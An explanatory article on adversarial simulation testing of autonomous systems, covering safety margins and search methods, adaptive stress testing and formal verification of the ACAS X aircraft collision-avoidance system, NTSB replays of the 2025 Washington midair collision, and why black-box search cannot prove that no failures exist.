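# Adversarial simulation testing of autonomous systems: what it can and cannot show where lives are at stake

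## How adversarial simulation testing works

Adversarial simulation testing is a method for finding dangerous failures in autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software and, more recently, AI agents. Engineers run the system repeatedly in simulation, and an algorithm changes the simulated conditions between runs to try to make the system break a stated safety requirement. The algorithm uses the results of earlier runs, so if a change brought the system closer to an accident, later runs go further in the same direction. This process, called adversarial search, differs from conventional simulation testing, which uses a fixed list of situations or draws them at random.

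Testers use simulation because fatal situations are rare in ordinary traffic, and staging them on public roads would endanger the people the test is meant to protect. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, note that road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change may require new evidence. Most of the driving is therefore simulated. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports in its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it drives millions of miles a week on the road, and tens of billions in simulation.

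### A car and a pedestrian

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) built a test for Autoware Mini, a driving program that the University of Tartu uses on an experimental car. In the test, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it.

The driving program is the system under test, meaning the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose failures the tester seeks. The simulator computes the road, the pedestrian, the sensor readings and the car's motion. A failure is any violation of the safety requirement, which here is that the car must not come within 1 metre of the pedestrian while it is moving. A disturbance is anything in the simulated world that the tester can vary. The disturbances here are the car's set speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the distance between the two when the pedestrian sets off. Other tests vary sensor noise, weather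 or the behaviour of other drivers, often from second to second. A scenario is one course of events in the simulation, fixed by a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.

The search algorithm picks values for the disturbances, the simulator plays the scenario out, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next values. Sorokin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with 20 scenarios spread over the permitted ranges. It favours the more dangerous ones, recombines them (the car's speed from one, the pedestrian's distance from another), shifts some values at random and repeats. In a detailed simulator, three-hour searches of this kind ran 360 scenarios and found 76 failures on average.

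Adversarial simulation testing works only if the simulated world reacts to the car. Waymo points out that vehicles in a replay of recorded traffic behave the same way whatever the car under test does. A recording from a car that braked late also cannot show what its sensors would have picked up if it had braked earlier.

The algorithm needs access only to the driving program's inputs and outputs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, contrast this black-box approach with formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists. Formal verification is difficult to apply to large systems and generally infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters. Black-box search can test such systems, but it can't prove that they have no failures.

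### The safety margin

After each run the algorithm needs to know how things went, and "pass" or "fail" is a poor answer. A better one is the safety margin, a number saying how far the run stayed from failure. Let $d(t)$ be the actual distance between car and pedestrian at time $t$, and $d_{\text{req}}(t)$ the distance that the requirement demands at that time. The margin of the run is

$$m = \min_{t}\,\bigl[\,d(t) - d_{\text{req}}(t)\,\bigr],$$

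where $t$ ranges over the moments at which the car is moving. The minimum matters because one bad moment is enough: an average over the run would let thirty calm seconds hide half a second of disaster. A positive margin means a safe run and a negative one a failure.

Suppose that the pedestrian sets off at a walk in the first run, a brisk walk in the second and a jog in the third, and that the car's closest approach is 4.0, 2.2 and 1.2 metres. If the car must stay at least 1 metre away, all three runs pass, with margins of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2 metres. An algorithm that receives only pass or fail results has no basis for choosing which way to change the pedestrian's speed. The margins shrink as the pedestrian gets faster, so an algorithm that receives them should try a still faster pedestrian next. This guidance matters more when failures are rare. If one scenario in a million fails, random sampling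 needs about a million runs on average to find the first failure. At 30 seconds per run, as in the pedestrian test, that takes close to a year on one machine.

Researchers call this number robustness and extend it to more complicated requirements. In one example from the survey by Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough for safety, so the margin at each moment is the larger of the two surpluses, and the margin of the flight is again the minimum over time. When quantities are combined this way, the one with the larger numbers can dominate the result.

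A steadily shrinking margin can also lead the search to a cluster of near misses when the real failures lie elsewhere, beyond scenarios that look safer. An algorithm that only moves to scenarios with smaller margins gets stuck at the near misses, so practical methods keep some randomness or restart from new scenarios.

Time to detect, which the margin also does not measure, is the time from the start of a failure until the system or a person supervising it recognises the failure. Time to recover is the time from detection until the system is back in a safe state and stays there.

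### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that people easily confuse. Here, $x$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, $m(x)$ is the resulting margin, and $p(x)$ is the probability of that sequence in the real world.

The simplest task is falsification, which means finding any one scenario in which the system fails:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } m(x) < 0.$$

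Falsification is good at exposing faults that no designer thought of, but it also readily produces failures that reveal no fault in the system. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, even with no reaction delay, so it cannot brake in time for a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods built around critical situations reject driving programs for failing tests that the vehicle could not physically pass.

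Searching for the most likely failure is one remedy:

$$\text{maximise } p(x) \text{ subject to } m(x) < 0.$$

If the car fails both with a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace and with one sprinting, the search now ranks the walking case higher. Adaptive stress testing, a method best known from work on aircraft collision avoidance, works this way. The tester has to supply $p(x)$ from recorded data or expert judgement.

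The last task is to estimate the probability that the system fails at all:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr\,[\,m(x) < 0\,], \quad \text{with } x \text{ drawn from } p.$$

A regulator deciding whether to approve a system would want this figure most, and it is the hardest to get. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks at around one in a hundred million hours of operation. If a system failed at that rate, plain random simulation would produce an average of one failure per hundred million simulated hours. Any error in $p(x)$ also affects the estimate. If the model understates how often people run across roads, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

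The survey sorts the search algorithms into four families. Optimization methods, including the evolutionary search in the pedestrian test, treat the scenario as a list of numbers and adjust them to reduce the margin. Path-planning methods build the scenario step by step, looking for a route through the simulated world's possible states to one in which the system has failed. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose each disturbance based on the current state, and rewards it for causing a failure. Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common than they really are, then weights each failure by how rare its conditions are in reality, which gives a probability of failure from far fewer runs.

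### Completeness and validity

If a search finds no failures, whether that shows the car is safe depends on both the completeness of the search and the validity of the simulation. A search is complete if finding no failure proves that none exists in the space searched. A simulation is valid to the degree that what happens in it would also happen in the real world.

Testing every possible scenario quickly becomes impractical, as the pedestrian test shows. With ten settings for each of the three disturbances, there are 1,000 scenarios, which take about eight hours of detailed simulation. With a hundred settings each, there are a million scenarios, which take nearly a year, and a failure could still occur between two neighbouring settings. Sorokin and colleagues also ran a motorway test with eleven parameters, where ten settings each would make a hundred billion scenarios. Engineers therefore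 measure coverage instead, meaning how much of the space of scenarios a test has reached. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same trade-off between fine and coarse grids, and adds that full coverage may be impossible even with unlimited data.

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs for two kinds of consistency. The first was whether a program that passes one test also passes a similar test that should be no harder, such as one with a slower pedestrian at the same distance. The second was whether a program that passes a manoeuvre also passes when it starts from a point partway through. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A pass in one scenario is therefore not a reliable sign of a pass in similar ones, and passes across a grid of scenarios are weaker evidence than they look.

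Sorokin and colleagues measured how much a search can miss. They ran the pedestrian test with four search methods, pooled the failures and sorted them into groups of similar ones. Searching only in the detailed simulator reached 60% of the groups, despite the many failures it found. The other 40% are known only because other methods found them, and nobody knows how many groups all four missed. In a companion article to the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure.

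Simulation results can be wrong in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than real driving, so failures that would occur on the road never appear in testing. False alarms come from faults in the simulator itself, and engineers spend time on problems that the real car does not have. False confidence is more dangerous when lives are at stake.

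Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulator gives the driving program the pedestrian's exact position and uses a simplified model of the car's motion. In the detailed one, the program has to work out the position from simulated laser measurements. In the Autoware Mini tests, which also included a car cutting in, the two simulators agreed on whether the program failed in 78.5% of scenarios, but nearly all of those scenarios were safe in both. The simple simulator missed about nine in ten of the failures that occurred in the detailed one.

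Even when the detailed simulator agrees with another simulator, both can be wrong about what happens on the road. Evidence from comparisons with real roads is thin. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 report how often the car passed its tests or handed control back. A better camera image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car would have barely stopped in time. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a 99.7% "realism score" for the robotaxi developer Waabi, based on the company's own paired tests. A high overall match between simulated and real driving is welcome, but it doesn't show how closely the two match in the few scenarios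 where the car ends up within a metre of someone.

The pedestrian test can achieve completeness without validity, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer runs all million scenarios in the low-fidelity simulator and the car never fails. The search is complete down to the spacing of the grid. But on a real street, a pedestrian in a dark coat returns a weak laser signal, and the program recognises the person half a second late. At 50 km/h the car travels seven metres in that time, more than enough to use up the margin. Now suppose the engineer uses a simulator that matches the real car almost perfectly, and the car passes all 360 scenarios tested. Each result is trustworthy, but the tests did not include the one combination of speeds and distance that would kill the pedestrian.

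A search is also complete only for the range of scenarios that the tester defined. In all of the million scenarios, the pedestrian walks straight across, so no amount of searching will find one who stops halfway and turns back. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. Such an omission is best treated as a problem of validity, since the simulated world lacks something that the real one contains.

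The two weaknesses matter more when a search finds no failures, because that result depends on both the completeness of the search and the validity of the simulation. If the search does find a failure, the unexplored space doesn't undermine the finding, and the only doubt is whether the failure would happen on the road. Sifakis raised both objections in an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*) when asked about an American claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He dismissed the figure because nobody had shown how the simulated miles correspond to real ones under stated weather, road conditions and vehicle set-up, and because automated driving has no accepted standard of coverage for judging whether the miles included the dangerous cases.

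## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely collision

The United States and other countries require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. The current device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), will raise many more needless alarms as air traffic grows, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X. During development, the FAA gave prototypes to a validation team from NASA, Stanford and other institutions, which tried to make the prototypes fail in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its results.

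ACAS X's decisions were computed rather than written by hand. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of partly random moves, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for every alert. A computer then calculated a score for each possible instruction in each of a vast grid of situations. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are, interpolates between the nearest entries in this table and issues the instruction with the best score. The instructions, or advisories, are purely vertical, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". They typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

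A failure here is a near mid-air collision, defined in the previous section as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Because alerts are penalized too, the designers accepted from the start that some near collisions would remain. A system that warned pilots whenever a collision was faintly possible would prevent more of them, but pilots would not tolerate it. The testers therefore wanted to know which near collisions remained and how likely they were, which no one can work out by reading a table with billions of entries.

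### Scripts, random traffic and proof

An expert can write down difficult encounters and simulate them, but the list will include only encounters the expert imagined. Testing combinations of settings systematically covers a little more, but an aircraft encounter has far more settings than the pedestrian test in the previous section. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, each pilot gives three commands (acceleration, climb rate and turn rate) at each one-second step, for up to 50 steps. Two pilots can therefore make up to 300 separate choices, and ten options for each would make $10^{300}$ scenarios.

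Random simulation draws the choices from a statistical model instead. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built such a model from radar recordings of the entire US airspace. In nearly six million encounters generated from the model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ (about one in 5,700 encounters) with a late version of ACAS X and $2.179 \times 10^{-4}$ (about one in 4,600) with TCAS. Random simulation is the right way to estimate a rate like this, but it is a slow way to learn how failures happen.

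Formal proof could rule failures out, but for a system this large engineers usually have to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. They had to do both for the ACAS X proofs described below.

Adversarial search gives up the guarantee of a proof, but it can run the actual ACAS X software inside a detailed simulator.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Lee and colleagues set up the search as a Markov decision process. In such a process, a decision-maker repeatedly observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with some chance involved. In the test, the decision-maker is the search algorithm, its actions are the disturbances, and it receives a reward for bringing the aircraft together. ACAS X was itself derived from a Markov decision process, in which the system picks advisories to keep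 aircraft apart.

The disturbances in the ACAS X tests were the pilots' own commands, meaning how each pilot would turn, climb or change speed when not following an advisory. The starting positions came from the encounter model and stayed fixed throughout a search. From that start, the algorithm looks for the most likely failure, as described in the previous section. The likelihood of a path is now a product over its steps, $\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its likelihood under the encounter model. A learning algorithm needs this goal in the form of a reward for each step:

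$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end.} \end{cases}$$

The reward uses a logarithm because the algorithm adds up rewards, and adding logarithms ranks paths in the same order as multiplying likelihoods. For example, two three-second paths might both end in a near collision, one with step likelihoods of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the other with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001. The products are 0.05 and 0.00025, and the logarithms add up to −3.0 and −8.3, so the algorithm ranks the first path higher because its last step is far more likely.

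The miss distance $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. It serves as the safety margin, though it does not match the definition of failure exactly. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically are 427 feet apart and count as safe, while two aircraft 499 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically are 507 feet apart and count as a near collision. The mismatch does little harm because every near collision earns the same bonus $R_E$ regardless of distance, but it can mislead the algorithm before it finds a near collision.

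The bonus has to be large enough that an improbable flight ending in a near collision scores better than an ordinary flight that ends safely. Once the algorithm has found a near collision, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

Lee and colleagues put likelihood in the reward because almost any system fails if the events are unlikely enough. A pedestrian can step out too close for any car to stop, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and an aircraft about to pass safely overhead can dive.

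The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with an internal memory that carried over from one second to the next and could not be inspected, so the algorithm could neither read nor set the full state of the simulation. Lee and colleagues therefore controlled only the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates such numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step the algorithm passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw the pilots' next commands from the encounter model. The simulator then moves the aircraft forward by one second and returns the likelihood of those commands, the miss distance, and whether a near collision has occurred. To get back to an earlier moment, the algorithm restarts the encounter and replays the same seeds up to that point. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents this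 as an alternative to controlling every sensor, aircraft and pilot model explicitly.

A drawback of seeds is that neighboring values, such as 7 and 8, are unrelated, so the algorithm can't make a turn slightly sharper by changing the seed slightly. It can only learn that encounters beginning with certain seeds tended to end badly.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, suits this kind of learning. The root of the tree is the starting position, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that a particular string of seeds leads to. In every iteration the algorithm walks down from the root. At a node $s$ it chooses among the seeds $x$ it has already tried there, and takes the one with the highest value of

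$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward after choosing seed $x$ at this node, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen $x$ there. The second term, weighted by the constant $c$, is large for seeds with few trials, which keeps the algorithm from settling too early on whichever branch did well at first. When the walk reaches a situation not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it and simulates the rest of the encounter with random seeds, so the pilots fly as the encounter model predicts. It then updates $Q$ along the path with the total reward.

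There are so many possible seeds that, without a limit, the algorithm would try a new one every time and learn nothing about any of them. It therefore adds a seed at a node only while the number already tried there is below $k\,N(s)^{\alpha}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. With the team's settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. A two-aircraft search ran for 2,000 iterations and returned the best path it found as a list of seeds that reproduces the encounter exactly.

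### Near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters

Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. This is not a failure rate, because the starting positions came from a distribution chosen for its tendency to produce dangerous encounters, and the algorithm then steered both pilots towards a collision.

In several of the 18 encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first advisory and keep flying as they had intended until then, so an advisory that was right when ACAS X issued it can be wrong by the time the pilot follows it. In one encounter, ACAS X issued one aircraft a climb advisory, but the two aircraft crossed before its pilot responded, so it began climbing from below the other. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilots needed time to respond to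 that too, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

High turn rates made this worse. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, bearing and altitude, and a tight turn quickly shortens the time left. In one case, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. In another, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the delay, then complied. ACAS X seemed to resolve most situations of this kind, and usually only a very aggressive manoeuvre defeated it. In a few near collisions, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards another just as they were about to pass.

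Those last cases are close to the absurd events that the likelihood term is supposed to screen out. The algorithm still found them because it returns the most likely near collision it can find from each start, and from some starts it found nothing more likely. Their low likelihood does give engineers a reason to treat them as low priority. Lee and colleagues argue that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the model implies, since the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against such manoeuvres, but everyone would then get more alerts.

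With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The encounters began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre, which is a harsher and less realistic start. One pattern pointed to a design weakness. Collision-avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level and they go around it. In this pattern, all three received conflicting messages, so they followed the same climb rate and closed in on each other at the same height. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

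Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with plain random simulation, again on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, and random simulation found none. The result is convincing evidence that the tree search is useful for finding examples of failure from a given starting point. It is weaker evidence about overall failure rates, which the official studies could estimate using millions of runs.

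The search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters. Lee and colleagues state that it is uncertain whether none was reachable or the algorithm failed to find one. Since longer searches found more, 18 is best read as a minimum. In theory, this kind of tree search converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but that doesn't guarantee it will find the best path within 2,000 iterations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, draws the same conclusion about stress testing in general.

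The findings also depend on several assumptions in the simulator:

- The sensors had no noise.
- Pilots always obeyed advisories perfectly, five seconds after an initial one and three seconds after any later one.
- Every aircraft in an encounter carried the same collision-avoidance system.
- The pilots' own commands followed the Lincoln Laboratory model, and nothing else in the simulation was random.

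The search therefore could not find a near collision that requires a false altitude reading or a pilot who takes eight seconds to respond, however long it ran. The five- and three-second response times come from international aviation standards, and similar assumptions come up again in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The new system against the old one

Anyone replacing a safety system that already works well also needs to know whether the new one fails where the old one did not. One could search for failures of ACAS X and replay each of them with TCAS, but the search would pay no attention to TCAS while it ran and would turn up many encounters that defeat both. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds. The pilots behave identically in the two simulations until the systems' behaviour makes the flights diverge.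 The total reward is

$$G = g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}} + \text{the log-likelihoods of both runs},$$

where $g$ is $R_E$ for a run that ends in a near collision and $-d$ for one that ends safely. The algorithm scores best when the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft far apart.

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Comparing the number of starting positions is fairer, because paths from the same start are likely to resemble each other, and it favours ACAS X more strongly. These numbers are small, but they agree with the much larger random simulations.

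The individual cases are more useful to a designer than the totals. ACAS X avoids needless alarms partly by alerting later than TCAS, and the search found where this does harm. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory and they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they had crossed before the pilots could do so. It then strengthened the advisory in the same direction, which pushed them back together. TCAS's characteristic failure was to issue advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude and then reverse them. The pilots' delays then led to a second and a third crossing. ACAS X resolved that encounter by alerting slightly earlier and keeping the same advisory.

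The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### What the proofs cover

Other researchers on the project tried to prove that ACAS X gives safe advice. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined run 13, the version that Lee and colleagues tested with two and three aircraft. It is impossible to prove that near collisions never happen, because two aircraft can meet head-on with no room left to manoeuvre. Verifying the software directly is also infeasible, because there are too many cases to check. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) puts the number at half a trillion or more. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about idealised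 aircraft and then compared the ACAS X table with it.

In their model, both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the other aircraft, the intruder, also keeps a constant climb rate. The system knows all positions and speeds exactly. After an advisory, the pilot accelerates at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. For an instruction to climb, the slowest response allowed gives the lowest path the aircraft can take. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after $t$ seconds is at least

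$$h(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + vt & \text{while } t < (v_{\text{adv}} - v)/a \\[4pt] v_{\text{adv}}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{\text{adv}} - v)^2}{2a} & \text{from then on,} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the climb rate at the start, $v_{\text{adv}}$ is the advised rate and $a$ is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. An aircraft in level flight that receives the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) is thus at least 461 feet higher after 20 seconds. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the figure drops to 336 feet. The delay alone costs 125 feet, more than the vertical distance that defines a near collision.

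The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this lowest path. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, and extended the result to delayed responses. During the delay, the proof allows for any pilot acceleration up to a third of gravity in either direction. Within the model, the theorem holds for every combination of distances and speeds.

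The comparison with ACAS X covered all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. With a three-second delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory met the safety condition or no available advisory would have. The remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would cross in altitude well before they met and pass about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X issues "do not climb". The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet of its altitude. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve. In other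 counterexamples, ACAS X gave no advisory when an early one would have helped.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are harmless, because the theorem assumed that the pilot follows a single advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would correct itself a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to advisories that a later one can still make safe. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the delays and accelerations they assumed. Not all of these are dangerous either, since the condition is sufficient for safety but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Meeting the condition at every grid point would also not prove the table safe, because ACAS X interpolates between the points in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test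 rather than a verification.

Proof and search complement each other here because they cover different situations. The proof assumes a single intruder on a straight course, so it does not cover the tight turns, sudden dives and three-way coordination failures that Lee and colleagues found. The table comparison covered billions of situations that no search from a few thousand starts would visit. The one fault that both methods found was the "do not climb" fault, which the ACAS X team's own simulation tests turned up independently.

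Cleaveland and colleagues relax the most restrictive assumption in later proofs, which let the intruder turn and change its climb rate. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and prove that, under stated conditions, the pilot who receives the advisory always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. One condition is a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because a pilot cannot dodge a more agile aircraft indefinitely. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the earlier proofs, repeats that the models are safe only under assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time.

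### The Washington collision, replayed

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. The airliner's system, TCAS, announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb, because it suppresses such instructions below 900 feet during descent to avoid needless alarms. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports the investigators' conclusion that TCAS worked as designed.

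For the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MIT Lincoln Laboratory replayed the encounter with other equipment on board. It ran each configuration at least 100 times with different errors in the position data. The simulated pilots obeyed advisories after the same five and three seconds as in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these reductions in the risk of a near mid-air collision:

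| Equipment in the replay | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Airliner with TCAS, advisories allowed down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
| Airliner with ACAS X, advisories allowed down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| Helicopter with a draft version of ACAS X for rotorcraft, airliner with unchanged TCAS | more than 50% |

The current version of ACAS X would have warned the airliner's crew of traffic about eight seconds earlier. It would not have told them to climb, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS. No aircraft was regularly using the airliner version when the NTSB reported, more than seven years after RTCA accepted the standard. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on both new and existing airliners.

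The replays assume that a busy crew, a few hundred feet above the ground at night, would have obeyed within five seconds. A replay of one accident also cannot show how many needless alarms a lower altitude limit would cause on other approaches. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

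## Emergency braking: why a search cannot show that it found every failure

When a search ends without finding a failure, a longer search might still have found one. Lee and colleagues had this doubt about their 82 uneventful aircraft encounters. An invented system can show how large the doubt can be, because its inventor decides where the failure is.

This example uses a hypothetical emergency braking system that monitors the car in front and brakes when a crash is imminent. The tester describes each scenario with ten parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, how hard the car in front brakes, the grip and slope of the road, the weight of the load, the rain, the height of the sun and the temperature of the brakes. Each parameter is scaled from 0, its lowest value in the test, to 1, its highest. The system's only fault is that its radar filter, which should remove false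 echoes, also removes the real car in front when all ten parameters lie within certain ranges, each 0.05 wide. The system never brakes in those scenarios but works in all others.

The scenarios form a ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 1, and the failures fill a small cube of side 0.05 somewhere inside it. The volume of the small cube is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one ten-trillionth of the whole. None of the ten ranges is especially narrow by itself. On a speed scale from 0 to 130 km/h, a width of 0.05 is 6.5 km/h. The volume is tiny because ten such conditions have to hold at once.

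### With and without a slope

Suppose the tester picks scenarios at random, with every point of the space equally likely. If one run hits the failure with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $n \approx 3/p$. With $p \approx 10^{-13}$, a 95% chance of at least one hit therefore takes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ runs. At 30 seconds per run, the pace of the pedestrian test by Sorokin and colleagues, one machine would need 29 million years. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives a similar example of a car following another that may brake abruptly, where random testing can use almost all its runs on safe cases that reveal nothing.

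Adversarial search is far faster if the safety margin shrinks steadily as any one parameter approaches its dangerous range, regardless of the other nine. The tester can then hold nine parameters still, try 20 evenly spaced values of the remaining one, keep the value with the smallest margin and move on to the next parameter. The values are 0.05 apart and each dangerous range is 0.05 wide, so at least one value must fall within the range, and the tester can reach the failure in 200 runs, which take an hour and forty minutes.

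Now suppose the margin is exactly 1 metre in every scenario outside the failing cube. A good braking system may well produce a flat margin like this, because its designers want the car to stop the same distance short of the obstacle in all conditions. Every run outside the cube then returns the same number, so the algorithm cannot use the results to move towards the cube.

No cleverer algorithm can avoid this problem. Dividing the space into cells of side 0.05 gives $20^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{13}$. If the algorithm stops after fewer runs, at least one cell contains no tested scenario. A second braking system that fails throughout that cell and nowhere else would have produced a margin of 1 metre in every run, so the algorithm would have made the same choices and wrongly reported no failure.

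Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, calls this device a resisting oracle: "The bad problem is created after the method stops." The argument also applies to a real fault, such as the one in the filter, which was there long before testing began. The tester does not know which of the possible braking systems is being tested, and the results fit every system whose fault lies in an untested cell. Choosing cells at random doesn't help either. If the fault is equally likely to be in any cell, a million runs have at most a one in ten million chance of finding it, whatever the method.

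Real margins usually fall between the slope and the plateau. A tester can sometimes restore a slope by adding an internal quantity to the margin, such as how close the filter came to discarding the car in front. But that requires access to the system's internals and a good guess about which part might fail.

### What an added assumption buys

The plateau has a cliff in it: the margin is 1 metre just outside the failing cube and negative just inside. If the tester has some reason to rule out cliffs, passing tests prove much more. Suppose that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit, where the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any one parameter. If a tested scenario has margin $m$, then no scenario within a distance of $m/L$ can be a failure. Each test therefore clears a cube of side $2m/L$, and with $d$ parameters it takes about

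$$\left(\frac{L}{2m}\right)^{d}$$

tests to cover the space. With $L = 10$ and $m = 1$, each test clears a cube of side 0.2, and five of these fit along each edge. Ten parameters need $5^{10}$ tests, or about 9.8 million, which a thousand machines could run in under four days. Twenty parameters need $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, and the same thousand machines would take 90,000 years.

The assumption helps because it means that lower-than-normal margins surround the hidden fault. The margin can rise from zero to 1 metre only over a distance of at least 0.1, so a failing cube of side 0.05 sits inside a low-margin region of side 0.25. That region is nearly ten million times larger than the cube. Random testing would land in it after about a million runs, and a search could then follow the falling margins toward the failure.

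Nesterov proves a lower bound with the same formula, so no method can do better than an evenly spaced grid in the worst case. An adaptive search may still finish much sooner on a particular system.

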